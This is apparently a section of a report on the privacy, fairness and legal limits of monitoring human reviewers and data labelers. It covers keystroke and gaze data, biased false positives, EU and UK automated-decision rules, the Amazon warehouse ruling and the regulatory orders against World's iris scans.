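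## Privacy, fairness and the law on monitoring reviewers

A planted-error test records little more than whether the reviewer caught the error. Most other checks collect data about a person's body, habits or unfinished thoughts, which an employer could use to learn things unrelated to oversight.

### What the records can reveal

| Method | What it collects | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
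| Typing log with text | Every key press, including text the rater deletes | Abandoned opinions, or a password pasted by mistake |
| Typing and pointer timings | When keys and buttons go down and up, and the pointer's path | Tremor, injury, and the same person's accounts elsewhere |
| Window switching | When the worker leaves the page and returns | Breaks and working habits |
| Face check | Images of the face, or a template | Approximate age, apparent ethnicity, the room behind the worker |
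| Eye tracking | Where the person looks and for how long | Interests and signs of some neurological conditions |
| Signed approval | Who approved what, and when | Working hours |
| Planted errors | Catches and misses | Skill, which could affect pay or promotion |

Typing rhythm can contain signs of illness. In 2016, Giancardo and colleagues had 42 people with early Parkinson's disease and 43 people without it type on a laptop. A score based on how long they held down each key separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. That is too weak for a diagnosis, but a labeling company that stores months of key timings to catch stand-ins could search them for signs of a disease that a rater has not disclosed. A 2020 review by Kröger, Lutz and Müller concluded that gaze data can also carry information about a person's age, ethnicity, drug use and mental health.

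A typing template also works on any website where the person types. If two companies compared their templates, they might link a rater's accounts even if the rater had used an unlinkable personhood credential to keep the accounts separate.

### Collecting less

A company can often keep counts instead of content, though this makes a flagged paste harder to check. The page's script could compare the paste with the task and report only whether they match, but then nobody would see a telltale phrase like "Ask ChatGPT".

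Replacing the letters in a keystroke log hides what someone wrote, but the log can still reveal how well they wrote it. For a public contest in 2023, Vanderbilt University and the Learning Agency Lab released keystroke logs of essays with every letter and digit changed to "q", and asked contestants to predict each essay's grade. Contestants could still reconstruct the length of every word and paragraph. The best entries were typically off by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0.5 to 6, while guessing the average would have been off by about one point.

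How much accuracy the company loses by discarding data depends on what it wants to know. Choudhary and colleagues needed only two measurements to detect all their agents, so a company checking only whether a person is present might lose no accuracy by discarding the pointer's path. Recognizing a particular person takes more data. Li and colleagues' best error rate on one dataset roughly quadrupled when they left out the pointer's position on the screen.

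The rater's device can also protect privacy by doing the analysis itself and sending only the result, as a phone does when it checks a fingerprint. For typing and pointer records, this makes cheating easier, because the company has to trust a result from a machine that the rater or an agent controls. Secure hardware protects the fingerprint check, but an ordinary web page can't run its typing analysis on that hardware.

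An employer that measures catch rates over several months can delete each planted error after a few weeks and calculate the rates from running totals of tests and catches. But a reviewer who thinks a test was unfair needs the original request to prove it, so the employer should keep the details until the time for an appeal has passed. Deleting records early also makes it harder to find one person working on many accounts, since that requires comparing records across weeks.

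### Who bears the errors

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* advises researchers against adding their own checks on typing speed or window focus, because these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. It warns that hidden white text can catch people who use dark mode or assistive technology, such as a screen reader that reads the hidden words aloud. It also advises against using Prolific's own bot check in studies that require accessibility tools.

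An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate among people who use assistive tools. If a check wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 genuine raters, its false positive rate is 2%. But if 50 of the raters use assistive tools and ten of them are among the 20 flagged, the rate is 20% for that group and about 1% for everyone else. Small validation studies would probably miss the difference. Prolific's test of its bot check included 124 people, so if one person in 50 used such tools, it would have included two or three of them. With two such users in the test, a check that wrongly flags a fifth of them on average would have a 64% chance of flagging neither.

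Published accuracy figures for typing and pointer checks rarely break down errors by disability or first language, so the best measurements come from related tools. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of the essays as AI-written, but made few such mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. They looked for predictable wording, which is common among people with a smaller vocabulary. These detectors are old now, and typing checks use different evidence, but Condrey also lists second-language writers among the people a typing check might misjudge.

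Camera monitoring can also affect groups unequally. In a 2022 study of exam-monitoring software, Yoder-Himes and colleagues found that it flagged students with darker skin more often for possible cheating, and women with the darkest skin most often. In NIST's 2019 tests, many face-matching programs confused two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some ethnic groups than in others, while rates of wrongly rejecting the right person usually varied less than threefold. The most accurate programs showed much smaller differences. Confusing two people helps a stand-in pass when a company compares a rater's selfie with an earlier one, and locks out an honest newcomer when the company searches for duplicate accounts.

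### Pay and accounts after a flag

On Mechanical Turk, a client who rejects a piece of work doesn't pay for it. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, which many clients use to decide who can see their tasks. A worker with 196 approvals out of 200 has a rate of 98%. Three wrongful rejections in a row would cut it to 96.6% and exclude the worker from every task that requires 97%.

Prolific says that the measures it recommends to researchers can justify excluding someone's answers from an analysis but aren't in themselves grounds for rejecting the person's work. The researcher then bears the loss when a flag is mistaken. Mercor removes people as soon as it confirms AI use, so a rater's work depends on what Mercor counts as confirmation. Prolific reports that 98.7% of the flags from its check for chatbot use are correct, but warns that the check can wrongly flag people when a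 task requires outside research, as rating a factual answer often does.

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers some protection. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. It covers online work and self-employed people, so it probably applies to many labeling companies. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand written reasons and a review. The directive also bars platforms from identifying workers by searching a database of biometric data, so a company may compare a selfie with the account owner's own photograph but can't search everyone's faces for duplicates.

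An honest rater accused of using a chatbot may find it hard to prove otherwise. A paid retest on a video call would let the rater answer the accusation, and would take perhaps half an hour of someone's time.

### Rules that require a real review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, as a face-recognition camera does, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can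 waive this two-person rule for police, border and asylum work.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

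Article 14 requires a company to make oversight possible, but meeting that requirement doesn't show that a particular person read a particular case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the rule concentrates on providers, although design and working conditions also cause automation bias, and that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a screen carries a warning about automation bias, but finding out whether the warning works would require something like planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

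The other rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can avoid this rule by involving a human, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how much the human does. It can't avoid the AI Act in the same way. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft Commission guidelines state that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

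Courts have examined whether a company's reviewers do what the company says they do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found the human involvement little more than symbolic. Raters could make the same argument against a labeling company that closes their accounts after an automated flag.

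The UK has replaced its version of Article 22, as Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains. Since February 5, 2026, UK law has allowed more automated decisions, subject to safeguards. It now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what that takes. The person should:

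- review the decision at a point when the review can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the relevant data.

The guidance applies these criteria to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions remain solely automated. Organizations should also record how the human took part. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft in March 2026 and plans to use the guidance in a statutory code (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

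The ICO has already found rubber-stamping in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined believed their tools only supported human decisions, while the evidence suggested the tools were making the decisions. In one case, software scored candidates red, amber or green. The manager read the green applications but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicked the button, the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

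Average review time would hide this pattern. If the manager spends three minutes on each of 100 green candidates and two seconds on each of 400 red ones, the average is nearly 38 seconds. An employer would need times for individual decisions, or at least separate averages for each color, to notice that four fifths of the candidates got no real review.

The Dutch data protection authority published its own guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An earlier draft warned that time pressure and unclear interfaces can change the outcome, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Staffing and screen design are therefore part of the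 legal question. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* would also require a demonstrated ability to override the system. An employer could show this ability with catch rates.

Most engineers who approve an agent's commands fall outside both rules, because a command such as deleting backups isn't a decision about a person, and coding agents aren't usually high-risk. Article 14 doesn't cover raters either, because they help to train a system and don't oversee it in use.

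### Biometric data and consent

Under the GDPR, the legal status of a typing record depends on how the company uses it. Counting keystrokes to detect pasted text involves ordinary personal data, which a company may process on a legal basis such as legitimate interest. If the company uses typing rhythm to confirm who is at the keyboard, the record becomes biometric data. Article 9 prohibits that use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Inferring a tremor from the same record would produce health data, which Article 9 also protects.

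Consent is a weak basis for monitoring at work, because someone who may lose their job by refusing isn't free to refuse. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The ICO found that Serco had not shown why it couldn't use ID cards or fobs, and had not offered staff a clear alternative. A labeling company could argue that a card doesn't stop workers from renting out their accounts, but it would still have to explain why a less intrusive check, such as an occasional video call, wouldn't work.

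Illinois, by contrast, lets employers make consent to biometric collection a condition of the job. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of someone's iris, retina, hand or face. People can sue without showing any harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one.

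Repeated face checks used to multiply that risk. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. A company that took 100 selfies from each of 1,000 Illinois raters without a release could have owed $100 million at the lower rate. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind, which would reduce the total to $1 million. The law probably doesn't cover typing rhythm or pointer movement, since they aren't on its list of identifiers.

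### Is attention an emotion?

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* says the ban has applied since February 2, 2025. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports exceptions for medical and safety uses, and says the Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to emotions inferred from keystrokes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that emotion recognition remains legal in other settings.

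The ban appears not to cover detecting fatigue, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue with pain as a physical state and gives the example of detecting tired pilots and drivers. Attention is harder to classify. The Commission's non-binding guidelines allow a school to track where students look during an online exam, because this doesn't infer emotion, but they treat using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited.

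By analogy, an employer could probably record whether an engineer opened the list of files or looked at a particular line. Software that analyzed the engineer's face and reported "bored" or "engaged" would be much riskier, and the fine for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Calling the result an attention score wouldn't reduce the risk if the software inferred an emotion to produce it.

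A permitted system may still count as high-risk under the Act, which puts AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior in that category. From December 2027, an AI system that detects rubber-stamping could therefore need its own human overseer, who might also approve its outputs without checking them.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

The most detailed European ruling on this kind of monitoring concerns Amazon's French warehouses, where handheld scanners record workers' activity. In January 2024 France's data protection regulator, CNIL, announced a €32 million fine for what it called an "excessively intrusive" system (Brussels Signal, 2024). CNIL objected to measuring inactivity and scanning speed, and to keeping all the data for 31 days. Amazon called the findings "factually incorrect" and appealed, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator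 over staff monitoring*.

On December 23, 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, partly agreed with Amazon and cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) summarizes the ruling, and PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons for accepting all three disputed indicators.

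| Indicator | What triggers it | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans of stored items less than 1.25 seconds apart | It flags possible mistakes and doesn't set a required speed |
| Idle time | More than ten minutes without a scan during certain tasks | It ignores shorter pauses and doesn't govern legal breaks |
| Latency time | Inactivity just before or after a scheduled break | It covers only a short period |

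The retention period remained unlawful. Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days, for purposes including training advice and performance evaluation, without showing why each purpose required each indicator for that long. The court didn't set 31 days as a general limit.

A minimum review time for claims or approvals resembles the first indicator, because both flag work done too fast to be reliable. The ruling gives an employer some reason to think such a check could be lawful if its purpose is to find mistakes. It gives much less support for recording a reviewer's gaze all day, because that would lack the narrow triggers that persuaded the court.

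Employers may also have to keep some records for longer. The AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An employer could more easily comply with both the AI Act and data protection law by storing the record of who decided what separately from the typing or gaze data, and deleting the typing or gaze data much sooner.

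### Orders against World's iris scans

World's iris scans have led to disputes about consent, necessity and deletion in several countries.

| Date | Authority | Order | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Spain's data protection agency | Stop collecting data for up to three months | Poor information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent |
| March 2024 | Portugal's data protection authority | Stop collecting biometric data for 90 days | Scans of minors, poor information |
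| May 2024 | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Stop scanning faces and irises | Unnecessary and excessive collection |
| December 2024 | Bavaria's data protection authority | Provide a deletion procedure that complies with the GDPR | Inadequate control over stored iris data |
| January 2025 | Brazil's data protection authority | Stop paying people for scans | Payment could undermine free consent |
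| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | Delete the data within seven days | Payment as an inducement, no adequate impact assessment |

World accused the Spanish agency of spreading inaccurate claims about its technology and of circumventing EU law, which makes the Bavarian authority the company's lead regulator. It also appealed the Bavarian order. World argues that it no longer holds personal iris data, because it splits each iris code among separate organizations, none of which can reconstruct it alone. It also says that the Orb deletes its images by default once the person has a copy on their phone.

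Splitting the code reduces the damage from a leak, but the system must still be able to use the pieces to recognize someone who tries to enroll again. If World removed every trace of a person who asked for deletion, that person could get a second credential. A limit of one credential per person therefore conflicts with complete deletion, whether or not a court rules the pieces anonymous.

The orders in Brazil and Kenya may also matter for labeling companies. If a small payment can make consent to an iris scan doubtful, so can requiring the scan for paid work.

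### Whether monitoring improves the work

Employers have good reasons to monitor reviewers. Patients, job applicants and users bear the harm when a reviewer approves without looking, and honest raters lose work to people who work faster by submitting a chatbot's answers. Monitoring has also changed behavior in other jobs. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Detected theft fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, much more than the drop in theft could explain. The researchers think staff put more effort into selling once stealing became riskier.

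Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people in a 2023 analysis and found essentially no relationship between electronic monitoring in the workplace and performance (a correlation of −0.01). Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), and workers had better attitudes when it was open and less invasive. Few of these people reviewed AI output, and the average could be near zero because some systems help performance and others harm it.

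Monitoring may encourage the conduct it is meant to prevent. Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a set of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. The monitored half cheated more. The researchers argue that people who feel watched also feel less responsible for their own behavior. If raters respond the same way, a company that records every keystroke might get more pasted verdicts from those who find a way around the log.

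Workers can also object that monitoring blames them for a workload their employer set. If an employer sends an engineer more requests than anyone could read in a day, the reading traces will show that the engineer skipped some, and a signed approval will identify the engineer as the person to discipline. An employer has a weak case for installing an eye tracker if it hasn't first compared the workload with the available time, as in Naito's condition.
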